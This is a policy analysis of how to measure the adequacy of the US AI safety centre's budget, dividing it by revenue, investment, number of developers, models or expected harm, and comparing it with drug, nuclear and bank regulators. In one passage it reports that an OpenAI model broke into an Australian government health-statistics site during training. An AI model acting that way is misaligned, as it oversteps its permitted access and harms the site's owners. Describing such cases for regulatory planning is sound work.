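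Their regressions compared regulators' resources with four measures of a country's stock market: its total value, trading volume, the number of domestic firms listed and new share offerings. When they reran the earlier analysis, resources were statistically significant in 14 of the 16 times they appeared, and the index of legal powers in three of 12. When they then controlled for private enforcement, meaning disclosure rules and investors' ability to sue, staffing remained significant in 19 of 20 regressions and budgets in all of them. A budget one standard deviation higher, or $108,600 more per billion dollars of GDP, was associated with a stock market nearly twice the average size.

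These results depend somewhat on a few unusual countries. Hong Kong has an enormous market and a large regulator. Nigeria's reported budget, relative to GDP, was four times that of the United States, and Jackson and Roe suspected a misplaced decimal point. With a method that reduces the influence of outliers, staffing was significant in only eight of 20 regressions on the extended sample, and budgets in 11. Dropping only Nigeria made the link stronger. Resources also did not predict how efficient or stable a market was, so a larger market is not proof of better supervision.

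The choice of denominator may have contributed to the disagreement with earlier work. La Porta and colleagues had reported that a regulator's number of employees was insignificant, but, as far as Jackson and Roe could tell, without scaling it to the size of the country. Jackson and Roe had divided both budgets and three of their four market measures by GDP, and two ratios that share a denominator can move together for that reason alone. When they divided budgets by population instead, budgets remained significant in all 20 regressions.

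Jackson and Roe were cautious about whether funding regulators causes markets to grow. Investors may put more money into a market they trust, but a country with many shareholders may also demand a stronger regulator. They expected both to be true, but they lacked the data to follow countries over time and had no outside influence on budgets that would let them separate the two effects.

### When regulation changes the size of the market

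If better supervision enlarges a market, dividing by market size hides some of the improvement. Suppose a regulator's budget is $b$ and the market's size is proportional to $b^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage rise in the market that follows a one per cent rise in the budget. Then

$$\frac{\text{budget}}{\text{market size}}\propto b^{\,1-\varepsilon}.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 1, the ratio stays the same however much the government spends. When $\varepsilon$ is above 1, each budget increase makes the regulator look worse funded.

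Jackson and Roe's estimate shows how large the distortion could be. The French figure implies a mean budget of about $87,000 per billion dollars of GDP, so adding one standard deviation multiplies the budget by about 2.25. If the whole correlation were causal, that increase would nearly double the market's value. The regulator would have more than twice the money, but its budget divided by the market's value would rise by only about an eighth. The true distortion is probably smaller, because some of the correlation comes from larger markets leading to larger budgets.

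Regulation can also shrink an industry. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed half of America's reactors and kept its budget, its budget per dollar of nuclear electricity sold would roughly double. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the launch of its next model over safety concerns, PYMNTS reported. If a regulator had ordered the halt, the lost sales would have raised its capacity ratio. A regulator that allowed the launch would have had a lower ratio and seemed to need more money.

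Jackson and Roe largely avoided this problem by dividing by GDP and population, which a securities regulator barely affects. That works for comparing countries, but not for comparing industries within one country, because both regulators' budgets are divided by the same number. The FDA's budget is still 670 times CAISI's after dividing both by American GDP. A comparison between AI and drugs needs a denominator specific to each industry, and the regulator can usually influence that.

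The choice of denominator also affects whether a country's spending looks unusually high. In *Variation in the Intensity of Financial Regulation*, Jackson (2005) found that financial regulation cost substantially more in the United States than in most other places, even after adjusting for the size of its markets. Jackson describes these international comparisons as tentative in the published version (2007). If American regulation helped those markets grow, adjusting for their size understates the difference.

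A budget also doesn't show how a regulator uses its money. Jackson found securities enforcement much more intense in the United States than in Britain or Germany. According to Jackson and Roe, American and British regulators have similar resources, but the Americans impose more public sanctions. Two regulators with similar capacity ratios can therefore treat the firms they oversee very differently. Counting penalties instead would not settle which regulator is stronger. Jackson and Roe point out that a regulator may impose few fines because firms are too afraid of it to break the rules.

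## Dividing by investment

A regulator planning its staff needs to know what AI companies will release next. Investment gives an earlier signal of this than revenue, which mostly comes from models already released. According to leaked accounts described by TechSpot, OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, against revenue of $3.7 billion, and $19.18 billion in 2025, against revenue of $13.07 billion. Anthropic buys computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It earned 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Measuring the company by its revenue in early 2025 would have missed growth for which it was already buying capacity.

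Regulators take a year or more to turn a budget into trained staff, so investment, which comes before revenue, is a suitable denominator for budget planning. It also gives a usable ratio for a company with no revenue yet.

### Capital expenditure, research and funding

"Investment" in AI can mean any of three sums. Capital expenditure is what companies spend on long-lived assets, which for AI are mostly data centres and their chips. Research and development spending is what AI developers pay to design and train models, including the computing power they rent. Funding raised is the money investors put into a company, which it may not spend for years.

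By the end of October, the four largest cloud and internet companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) planned between $720 billion and $740 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a blogger's running tally. At the midpoint of $730 billion, CAISSI's $10 million budget is 1.4 cents for every $1,000 the companies plan to spend. In January their guidance was about $640 billion, so the ratio fell by an eighth in nine months because the companies raised their spending plans. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. If the companies spent that much and Congress doubled CAISSI's budget to the $20 million in Jay Obernolte's bill, the ratio would be less than 50% higher than in 2026.

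Developers' research spending takes more estimation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. About half of its 2025 computing budget went to research, according to Gan's economics preprint *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The same share of the 2026 budget would be about $25 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Doubling that gives about $12 billion for the year, which is probably too low because the company's computing bill was rising quickly. The two estimates total about $37 billion, and CAISSI has 27 cents for every $1,000 of that.

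Using research spending also makes it possible to include Google, whose AI revenue is hard to separate from its advertising revenue. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that Alphabet had a third-quarter operating loss of $7.66 billion on activities it runs at group level, and that it attributed the loss mainly to AI research. Four such quarters would add about $31 billion. The loss is a rough substitute for Google's research spending because it includes other costs and is net of any income.

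| Meaning of "investment" | Amount, 2026 | CAISSI budget per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the four companies | $730 billion | 1.4 cents |
| Funding raised: OpenAI's March round alone | $122 billion | 8 cents |
| Research spending: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | $68 billion | 15 cents |
| Research spending: OpenAI and Anthropic | $37 billion | 27 cents |

CAISSI therefore looks about twenty times better funded in the bottom row of the table than in the top row. Dividing by research spending instead of revenue changes little, since the two research figures fall on either side of the 17 cents obtained with revenue. Dividing by capital expenditure makes CAISSI look twelve times worse funded than dividing by revenue does.

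The funding figure depends heavily on when companies raise money. OpenAI could raise nothing in 2027 and still train more models than in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand. The total raised is therefore a poor measure of what it has built so far. Funding raised, preferably averaged over several years, is better suited to comparing countries' priorities, as the Center for AI Policy did with private investment.

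### What capital expenditure includes and omits

Much of the $730 billion has nothing to do with frontier models. On Fitzgerald's figures, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65 per cent, of the company's $78.7 billion capital expenditure in the third quarter. The rest went to its other businesses, including warehouses and deliveries. If that share held for the whole year, Amazon would spend $77 billion outside its cloud business, 1.5 times OpenAI's entire computing budget. The cloud business also serves customers who run ordinary websites and databases.

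Not all AI chips serve frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Meta also uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram, and Google rents many of its chips to other companies. Halving the denominator to account for this would raise CAISI's ratio to nearly 3 cents.

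Even when a data centre is used to train frontier models, the company that built it may not be the developer under oversight. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Counting by builder would assign those chips to xAI, but a government tester would examine the models Anthropic trains on them. Per-company comparisons should assign computing power to whoever uses it.

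The four-company total also leaves out xAI's data centres and about $161 billion of equipment that Anthropic is leasing from the chip company Broadcom over five-year terms. Meta owns only 20 per cent of two data centre projects with an expected cost of $41 billion and will rent the buildings when they are ready. Meta's capital expenditure would exclude its partners' share, even though the chips inside will do the same work as chips in buildings Meta owns.

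Capital expenditure is a better denominator for a body that oversees computing power, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security with its chip controls, than for an office that tests finished models. That spending is several steps removed from the models the office tests.

### Counting money once and in the right year

Adding different kinds of investment counts some of the money more than once. In 2025, $10.59 billion (55 per cent) of OpenAI's research spending went to Microsoft, which spends heavily on data centres and buys chips to fill them. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Suppose Amazon invests $1 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic uses it to rent computing power from Amazon, and Amazon buys chips with the rent. The same $1 billion is counted as Anthropic's funding, Anthropic's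 research spending, Amazon's capital expenditure and the chip supplier's revenue, so an analyst who adds all four will report $4 billion of investment.

The safest approach is to choose one kind of spending and use it throughout. Adding research spending to capital expenditure barely changes the ratio, because capital expenditure is so much larger. But adding OpenAI's $122 billion funding round to the $68 billion of research spending nearly triples the denominator, and some of the money raised will later pay for the same research.

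Capital expenditure also needs to be spread over the years in which companies use the assets. Alphabet put about 65 per cent of its technical investment in the third quarter into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The remaining 35 per cent went into data centres with lives of seven to 40 years. Counting a server's full price in 2026 overstates the industry's size that year and understates it over the next five.

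Spreading matters most for an industry that is growing fast. If spending grows steadily at a continuous rate $g$, and each asset lasts $L$ years and loses value evenly, then

$$\frac{\text{yearly charge for all assets in use}}{\text{this year's spending}}=\frac{1-e^{-gL}}{gL}.$$

If spending does not grow, the yearly charge equals the year's spending, because the charges for old assets add up to the price of the new ones. The four companies' spending has grown by about 70 per cent a year since 2024, which makes $g$ about 0.53. For servers with six-year lives, the yearly charge is then only 30 per cent of the year's spending. Applying Alphabet's split to all four companies reduces $730 billion to between $155 billion and $210 billion, depending on how long the buildings last, and raises CAISSI's ratio to between 5 and 6.5 cents. The reduction is probably a little too large, because the companies'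 spending grew more slowly before 2024, so older assets make up more of the total than the formula assumes.

Developers' computing costs need much less adjustment. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and Anthropic records the expense as the capacity becomes available, so its accounts already show the annual cost. The denominator should exclude both companies' long-term contracts. Tom's Hardware puts the total for Anthropic's contracts at about $800 billion, but some run until 2036, and Anthropic can leave one of the largest on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

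### Comparing AI with drugs, reactors and banks

Research spending is a natural denominator for drug regulation because the FDA's work begins long before a company has anything to sell. A company must apply to the FDA before it first tests a new drug in people, and the FDA then monitors the trials. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so they create work for the FDA without adding to the industry's revenue.

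Drug companies worldwide spend about $250 billion a year on research, a round figure like the revenue figures used earlier. Worldwide spending is the better match for the FDA's budget, since companies everywhere want to sell in the United States. The FDA human drugs programme's $2.5 billion comes to $10 for every $1,000 of research spending, between 37 and 68 times CAISI's ratio. Adding the British institute's budget to CAISI's, as in the revenue comparison, narrows the gap to between four and eight times.

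At the drug regulator's ratio of $10 per $1,000 of research spending, a public body overseeing AI research would have between $370 million and $680 million a year. Applying the same ratio to the $730 billion of capital expenditure would give $7.3 billion, more than the entire FDA budget. But that would compare research in one industry with construction in another, an easy mistake to make if both were labelled "investment".

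| Industry and body counted | Yearly research spending | Budget per $1,000 of research | Yearly capital expenditure | Budget per $1,000 of capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: CAISSI | $37–68 billion | $0.15–0.27 | $730 billion | $0.014 |
| Prescription drugs: FDA human drugs programme | $250 billion | $10 | | |
| Nuclear power: Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reactor work | | | $5 billion | $100 |
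| Large banks: Federal Reserve supervision | | | | |

The drugs row has no figure for capital expenditure because factories are only part of the FDA's work, and dividing the whole programme by the cost of factories would mix two activities. Nuclear research is left out because governments and reactor designers do much of it, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends most of its effort on the companies that run reactors.

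American nuclear operators spend roughly $5 billion a year on capital projects, about a seventh of their revenue, mostly to maintain and replace equipment. Relative to its industry's capital spending, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks about 7,000 times better funded than CAISSI. Nearly all of that gap reflects the age of the nuclear industry. Most American reactors are decades old, and inspectors still have to visit them however little their owners spend on construction. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion over about 15 years. Another project on that scale would add at least $2 billion a year to the denominator and cut the commission's ratio by more than a quarter, while giving it more licensing and construction inspection work.

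The cells for banks are empty because neither kind of spending has much to do with the risks that supervisors examine. A bank's capital expenditure goes on branches, computers and software, but its risks come mainly from its loans, its securities and how it funds them. It can double its lending without opening a branch. In bank supervision, "capital" instead means the shareholders' money available to absorb losses. An analyst could count loans and securities as a bank's investments, but that would measure the size of its balance sheet, which is not comparable to an AI developer's research budget.

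### Whether more investment means more to supervise

The case for dividing by investment assumes that a developer with twice the investment gives its regulator roughly twice the work. But much of the money never produces a model that a regulator would examine. Final training runs, which produce the models companies release, account for a small share of research computing. Epoch AI estimates the share at about 12 per cent (with a range of 6 to 24 per cent) for MiniMax, a Chinese developer, excluding its video models. OpenAI's share is similar. Much of the rest is used for experiments.

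Each new frontier model also takes more computing power than the one before it. Suppose a developer uses an amount $C$ of computing power for research in a year, puts a share $f$ of it into final training runs and needs an amount $c$ for each run. It then completes

$$N=\frac{fC}{c}$$

runs a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the computing power behind frontier training runs grew four- to fivefold, though data on the newest models are limited. If research kept the same share of the total and $f$ did not change, OpenAI would have completed the same number of runs each year or up to a fifth fewer. A regulator with a flat budget would have seen its ratio to computing power fall by three quarters without receiving any more models.

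This is a strong objection to using investment as a count of models, but a larger model can take longer to examine because it can do more. Gan's calculations suggest how large that effect might be. Gan assumes that the pace of capability progress rises with the square root of research computing power (an exponent of 0.5), so quadrupling the computing power doubles the pace. If testing work grew in proportion to new abilities, the regulator would need twice its budget rather than four times. Gan also tries other exponents. With the lowest, 0.3, quadrupling computing power speeds up progress by only half. With an exponent of 1, progress speeds up fourfold, and investment would be a good proxy for testing work.

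The split between research and customers can also change while total spending keeps rising. OpenAI put about three quarters of its computing budget into research in 2024 and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, the largest share that could have gone to paying customers fell from 38 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. Two developers with the same computing bill may therefore be preparing very different numbers of new models.

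Investment predicts supervisory work better if the regulator's job includes what happens inside companies before a release. The amendment asking CAISSI to assess trends in autonomous AI research is a step in that direction. If the centre's job expanded this way, experiments that never lead to a product would matter to it, much as failed drug trials matter to the FDA. Under CAISSI's current agreements, though, a developer can multiply its research budget without showing the centre any more models.

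## Dividing by the number of regulated firms

A regulator that watches a company year-round usually assigns specific staff to it. The Federal Reserve, for example, has a separate team for each of the eight American banking groups that pose the greatest risk to US financial stability. Each team monitors its bank, recommends its ratings and is the Fed's main contact with it. Staff per firm reflects this arrangement more directly than budget per dollar of revenue does.

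The number of firms also determines how much attention a government can give each one. Assigning a team of 20 to each company would take 100 people for five companies but 10,000 for 500, which is more than three times the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds a legal argument for treating the firm as the unit of oversight. It starts with SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below that threshold. Such models improve with more computing time to work on an answer, which a training threshold does not measure. Some dangers, such as an employee sabotaging a company's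 safety systems, also have little to do with any one model's properties. A law that regulates large developers as firms still covers them when their training methods change.

### How the Federal Reserve staffs its bank teams

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) uses internal records of hours worked in 2014 to describe bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Teams for the largest firms had between eight and 21 people and averaged 12. A senior officer and a deputy led each team, and the others specialised in the firm's finances, lines of business or governance. Separate risk departments lent each team between two and 18 specialists on long assignments, nine on average, so about 21 people supervised a typical large firm.

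One figure cited for the same year is 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. That is about right, but the New York records aren't enough to confirm it for all eight, because New York supervises only five of them. New York's averages also include foreign banks and nonbank companies, such as the insurer AIG.

Supervising five AI developers would take 75 to 100 people at 15 to 20 per developer, or 105 at the New York average. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical post at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that rate, 105 posts would cost about $37 million a year, nearly four times CAISI's present budget.

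Copying the Fed's arrangement in full would take more staff. Its programme for the largest banks also has five groups that compare the banks with one another on matters such as capital and liquidity. In 2014, the New York Fed's risk departments had 262 full-time-equivalent staff, of whom only 104 worked on the largest firms. Another 28 people analysed performance and capital across the industry.

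### How many AI developers there are

Between three and six American companies are at the frontier, depending on how far a company can trail the leaders and still count. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a range of five to ten, and Stein and colleagues assume six.

California's SB 53, the successor to the vetoed bill, puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly meet both of SB 53's thresholds. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia easily meet the revenue threshold, but companies do not always publish how much computing power they used to train a model, so the count is between five and eight firms.

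A revenue threshold can leave out an obvious frontier developer. Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was $386 million, so a law with this threshold would have exempted it from the heaviest duties in 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a threshold based on yearly spending on research or computing power, which would have covered it. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal law with a threshold based on computing power. The group gives the example of a hypothetical start-up whose next training run will use four times the threshold, so its engineers and lawyers can see that the law now applies.

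Counting the companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a much larger number, about 26 as of August 2025. Many of them are small firms that have never trained a frontier model. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Because signing is voluntary, the number of signatories is not the number of firms the EU's AI Office has to supervise.

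Some laws put duties on deployers, the organisations that use AI in their own work. The United States has about six million businesses with employees. If one in ten uses AI, there are about 600,000 deployers.

The table divides the budgets of CAISSI and the UK AI Security Institute by each count. CAISSI has $10 million. The institute has about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026. That is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million. This figure is more reliable than the $80 million implied by CAISSI's share.

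| Who counts as a firm | Firms | CAISSI per firm | UK institute per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US frontier companies, narrow count | 3 | $3.3 million | $30 million |
| US frontier companies, wider count | 6 | $1.7 million | $15 million |
| Upper figure from Ball and Ramakrishnan | 10 | $1 million | $9 million |
| Developers above the state-law thresholds | 5–8 | $1.3–2 million | $11–18 million |
| Signatories of the EU code | about 26 | $0.4 million | $3.4 million |
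| US businesses that use AI | 600,000 | $17 | |

The British cell in the last row is empty because the 600,000 businesses are American. Among the rows that count developers, CAISSI's ratio varies more than eightfold, so anyone quoting a budget per firm should say which firms it counts. A legislature could also double the budget per firm without changing the budget, by raising a threshold so that the law covered five companies instead of ten.

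### Budget and staff per firm

Five developers is a reasonable count for comparing AI with other industries, since it lies within or at the edge of every estimate of the frontier group. That gives CAISI $2 million per developer. At IFP's cost per post, its whole budget would pay for about 29 people, or six per developer. IFP puts the fiscal 2026 budget at $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. That would pay for 43 people, or about nine per developer, but the loan was due to run only until September 2026.

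The United States has 94 operating reactors, run by about 20 companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's $0.5 billion budget for reactor work comes to about $5 million per reactor or $25 million per company. At around $300,000 per post, that budget would pay for about 1,700 posts, or 18 per reactor and 85 per company.

The cost per firm is harder to estimate for large banks, because the roughly $1 billion spent on Federal Reserve supervision also covers many smaller banks. Dividing it by eight gives $125 million per large bank, which is too high. Counting only the 21 people who supervised a typical large firm in New York, at $350,000 each, gives about $7 million, which is too low because it omits staff who work across firms.

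| Body | Unit | Budget per unit | Staff per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | AI developer (5) | $2 million | about 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute | AI developer (5) | $18 million | |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reactor work | Reactor (94) | $5 million | about 18 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reactor work | Operator (about 20) | $25 million | about 85 |
| Federal Reserve supervision | Largest banks (8) | $7–125 million | 21 or more |
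| FDA human drugs programme | Drug company | | |

The British staff cell is empty because IFP's cost per post reflects American pay, so dividing the British budget by it could give a badly wrong staff estimate. The drugs row is empty because the FDA assigns its reviewers to applications, and a per-company average would describe very few companies, since they range from one-product start-ups to Pfizer.

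CAISSI still comes last, but by much less than when budgets are divided by revenue. The nuclear regulator has about 80 times as much money as CAISSI relative to revenue, 12 times as much per firm, and less than three times as much per reactor. The reactor is probably the better unit for nuclear power, since the regulator stations inspectors at each plant. The British institute has more money per developer than the nuclear regulator has per reactor, and its budget per developer falls within the wide range for banks.

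The American and British institutes test the same companies' models, so the number of developers cancels out, and CAISI would need $89 million to match the British institute per firm. IFP calculates that matching it as a share of total government spending would take $850 million, because the American government spends much more overall. Testing a model costs about the same whichever government does it, so $89 million is the more sensible target.

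IFP also estimated what CAISI needs by listing the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and costing the staff for each. The estimate was $26 million for a minimal version and $84 million for all the tasks, which is about $17 million per developer. That per-developer figure is very close to the British one, but the agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because IFP checked its estimates against staffing at the British institute.

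### What supervising a developer would involve

Neither institute supervises AI companies in the way the Fed supervises banks. Peter Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that a public body should. By supervision he means giving officials the power to gather a company's unpublished information and the discretion to decide what to do about it. Under his proposal, the law would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision.

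Wills doesn't estimate how many supervisors each developer would need, but the job he describes is large. Supervisors would read regular reports on safety measures and test results, ask for more information when something worried them, interview employees at all levels and observe internal meetings. They would also look for abilities a developer had discovered but not announced, and follow how it used AI in its own work. Much of this work continues between product releases, so a team assembled only to test a new model could not do it.

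Discretion increases a regulator's need for experienced staff. An official deciding whether to delay a launch has to understand the company's evidence well enough to argue with its engineers, while a checklist can be enough for enforcing a fixed rule. This supports having a permanent team for each developer, but it doesn't determine whether a government should hire six people or 20.

Wills's argument also favours keeping the number of supervised firms small. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would allow supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal and the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion. He thinks frontier developers meet that test and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples. With four firms, CAISSI's present budget would be $2.5 million per firm.

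Larger teams increase the security risk, which Wills lists among the main risks, because every official with access to a developer's secrets is another target for spies. He also worries that supervisors will become too deferential to companies that can pay them far more. Bank supervisors limit such deference partly by rotating staff. Eisenbach and colleagues report that the head of a New York team may normally stay no longer than five years, and that those at the largest firms had stayed 2.3 years on average. The team loses some knowledge with each rotation. A team of 12 can lose its leader and still know the company well, but this would be considerably harder for a team of six.

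Wills thinks a government could start with a light role, spreading good safety practices between developers, and expand it quickly if serious risks appeared. That would justify a small team at first, but the plan is risky if nobody has trained the additional staff by the time they are needed.

### What an average leaves out

Dividing by the number of firms treats a huge company and a small one as the same amount of work. The Fed scales its supervision to each institution's size and complexity, according to the Federal Reserve's *Large Financial Institutions*. Even among the largest firms in New York, the biggest supervisory team was more than twice the size of the smallest, and one firm had nine times as many risk specialists assigned to it as another. Examiners' hours rise with a bank's size, but less than proportionally.

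Differences in firm size also make it harder to use bank supervisory teams as a model for AI. JPMorgan had about 240,000 employees in 2014. If it had both the largest team and the most risk specialists, 39 supervisors covered it, or about one for every 6,000 employees. A team of 21 at Anthropic would mean one for every 250 employees. Matching banks on staff per firm would give AI developers far closer attention relative to their size. That may be appropriate, since a few hundred researchers can create a system that takes many people to understand, but it doesn't follow from the bank figures.

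The measure has the same weakness when firms merge. If two of the five developers merged, CAISSI's budget per firm would rise from $2 million to $2.5 million, even if both laboratories kept training the same models.

Some of a regulator's costs hardly depend on how many firms there are. A test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is expensive to design, but once it exists the regulator can use it on every developer's models. Let $K$ be the yearly cost of such shared work, $c$ the extra cost of each firm and $F$ the number of firms. The budget needed per firm is then

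$$\frac{K}{F}+c.$$

IFP's full estimate includes $52 million for CAISSI's main tasks, excluding support staff, contracts and computing, and $13.7 million of this is for monitoring the industry and running evaluations. Suppose this part grows in proportion to the number of developers and the rest is fixed. The budget would then be $10.4 million per developer with five developers and $6.6 million with ten. The centre would be equally able to do its job in both cases, but its budget per firm would be more than a third lower with ten developers.

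The number of regulated firms also doesn't show who they could harm. Bank supervisors try to take this into account when they decide which firms belong in the top group. According to an archived Federal Reserve page from 2020, banks with at least $100 billion in assets could face fewer rules than the very largest because their failure was less likely to damage the wider economy. AI can harm people who have no connection to the company that made it. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that governments and companies around the world shut down websites in October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Many of the affected organisations probably had no dealings with the models' developers, and CAISSI's budget per developer was the same before and after the shutdowns.

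### Other things to count

The number of models released is the natural denominator for a body that tests models. If five developers each released six models a year, CAISSI would have about $333,000 per model, enough for roughly one person for a year. The lowest estimate from Stein and colleagues' worksheet is 40 person-months per model, more than three times as much. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, and its human drugs programme has about $50 million for each, though that money also pays for overseeing trials that fail and medicines already on sale.

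Deciding what counts as a model is difficult. A developer may release a large version, a small version and an update a few weeks later, each needing a different amount of testing. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses a registration scheme for frontier models, which would give regulators an official count if its rules specified which releases count as separate models. The count should also include any foreign models the regulator tests. For example, NIST lists an assessment by the American centre of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which appears in none of the counts of American firms.

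Counting released models omits systems that a company uses only internally. The OpenAI model that broke into an Australian government health-statistics site did so during training, before release. Counting internal deployments, meaning each system a developer uses itself, would capture more of this risk. Internal deployments would be a good unit for the kind of supervision Wills proposes, but only a body with access to the company's records could count them. CAISSI can't demand those records, so for now the denominator would depend on what developers chose to disclose.

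Hadfield also discusses registering and identifying autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. A register could help investigators trace a harmful action to whoever was responsible, and a count of agents would show how much AI is acting in the world. But the count is a poor guide to how much testing a regulator has to do, because a company can run a million copies of one model after the regulator has tested it once.

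Data centres are fairly easy to count because they are large and stay in one place. They are a suitable denominator for a regulator concerned with physical security or the supply of chips, whose inspectors could visit them much as nuclear inspectors visit reactors. They are less useful for a regulator that tests or supervises developers, because developers often rent their sites and can train several models in one building or spread one training run over several buildings.

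The number of users is a better measure of how many people a faulty or manipulative product could reach. A regulator that handles complaints would expect more work from a chatbot with 100 million users than from one with 100,000. The number of users matters much less for the most dangerous abilities, since a single person with help from a model could cause a disaster. Developers also can't keep track of who uses a model once they publish it for anyone to download, and nobody can withdraw it after that.

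## Dividing by expected harm

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill all 340 million Americans within ten years. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion. The expected loss is 1 per cent of that, which is $34 trillion, or $3.4 trillion a year. CAISI's $10 million budget is about 0.0003 per cent of $3.4 trillion.

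The $3.4 trillion is the expected harm per year from that one outcome. As a denominator, expected harm covers developers with no revenue and unreleased models, but it depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure.

| Outcome | Chance over ten years | Cost if it happens | Expected harm per year | CAISSI budget per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Americans die | 1% | $3.4 quadrillion | $3.4 trillion | 0.3 cents |
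| All Americans die | 0.01% | $3.4 quadrillion | $34 billion | 29 cents |
| 10,000 deaths and $100 billion of damage | 10% | $200 billion | $2 billion | $5 |

CAISSI looks 1,700 times better funded in the last row than in the first. Anyone who accepts the 1 per cent chance can ignore the smaller disaster, since adding $2 billion to $3.4 trillion makes no practical difference. For someone who thinks extinction is impossible, the smaller disaster may make up most of the denominator.

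The $10 million is the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. No country could pay $3.4 quadrillion, which is more than 100 times America's yearly output. The valuation is therefore reasonable for small changes in the risk of extinction but not for near-certain extinction. It also doesn't count people who haven't been born yet.

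A break-even calculation avoids some of these difficulties. Dividing $10 million by $3.4 quadrillion gives about 3 in a billion. If a year of CAISSI's work reduces the chance of losing every American by at least that much, its benefits cover its cost. This threshold is the same whether the chance started at 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. For the smaller disaster, the work would have to reduce the probability by 1 in 20,000 to break even.

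### How much spending a risk justifies

An expected harm of $3.4 trillion a year doesn't justify spending $3.4 trillion a year, because spending is only worth the harm it prevents. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, derives a rule that takes this into account. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a person with income $y$ who spends $x$ on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest, $c=y-x$. The risk $\delta(x)$ falls as spending rises. If the person survives, the rest of life has value $V$, discounted by a factor $\beta$ because it lies in the future. The person chooses $x$ to maximise

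$$u(c)+\bigl(1-\delta(x)\bigr)\beta V,$$

where $u(c)$ is the satisfaction from consumption now. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety is worth exactly as much as the last dollar consumed:

$$u'(c)=-\delta'(x)\,\beta V.$$

Multiplying both sides by $x$ and dividing by $u'(c)\,c$ gives

$$\frac{x}{c}=\underbrace{\frac{-\delta'(x)\,x}{\delta(x)}}_{\text{effectiveness}}\times\underbrace{\delta(x)}_{\text{risk}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}}_{\text{value of life}}.$$

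Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk that follows a 1 per cent rise in spending. Jones suggests an effectiveness of at least 0.01, a risk of 1 per cent, and a value of life of 180 times yearly consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

Jones then builds a fuller model in which only part of the risk is avoidable and each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. In the baseline case, optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Halving the initial risk lowers optimal spending to 8.3 per cent. Because the inputs are so uncertain, he also runs 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 per cent and the avoidable share from between 0 and 100 per cent.

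| Simulations | Average optimal spending, share of GDP | Runs where spending nothing is best | Runs where at least 1% is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
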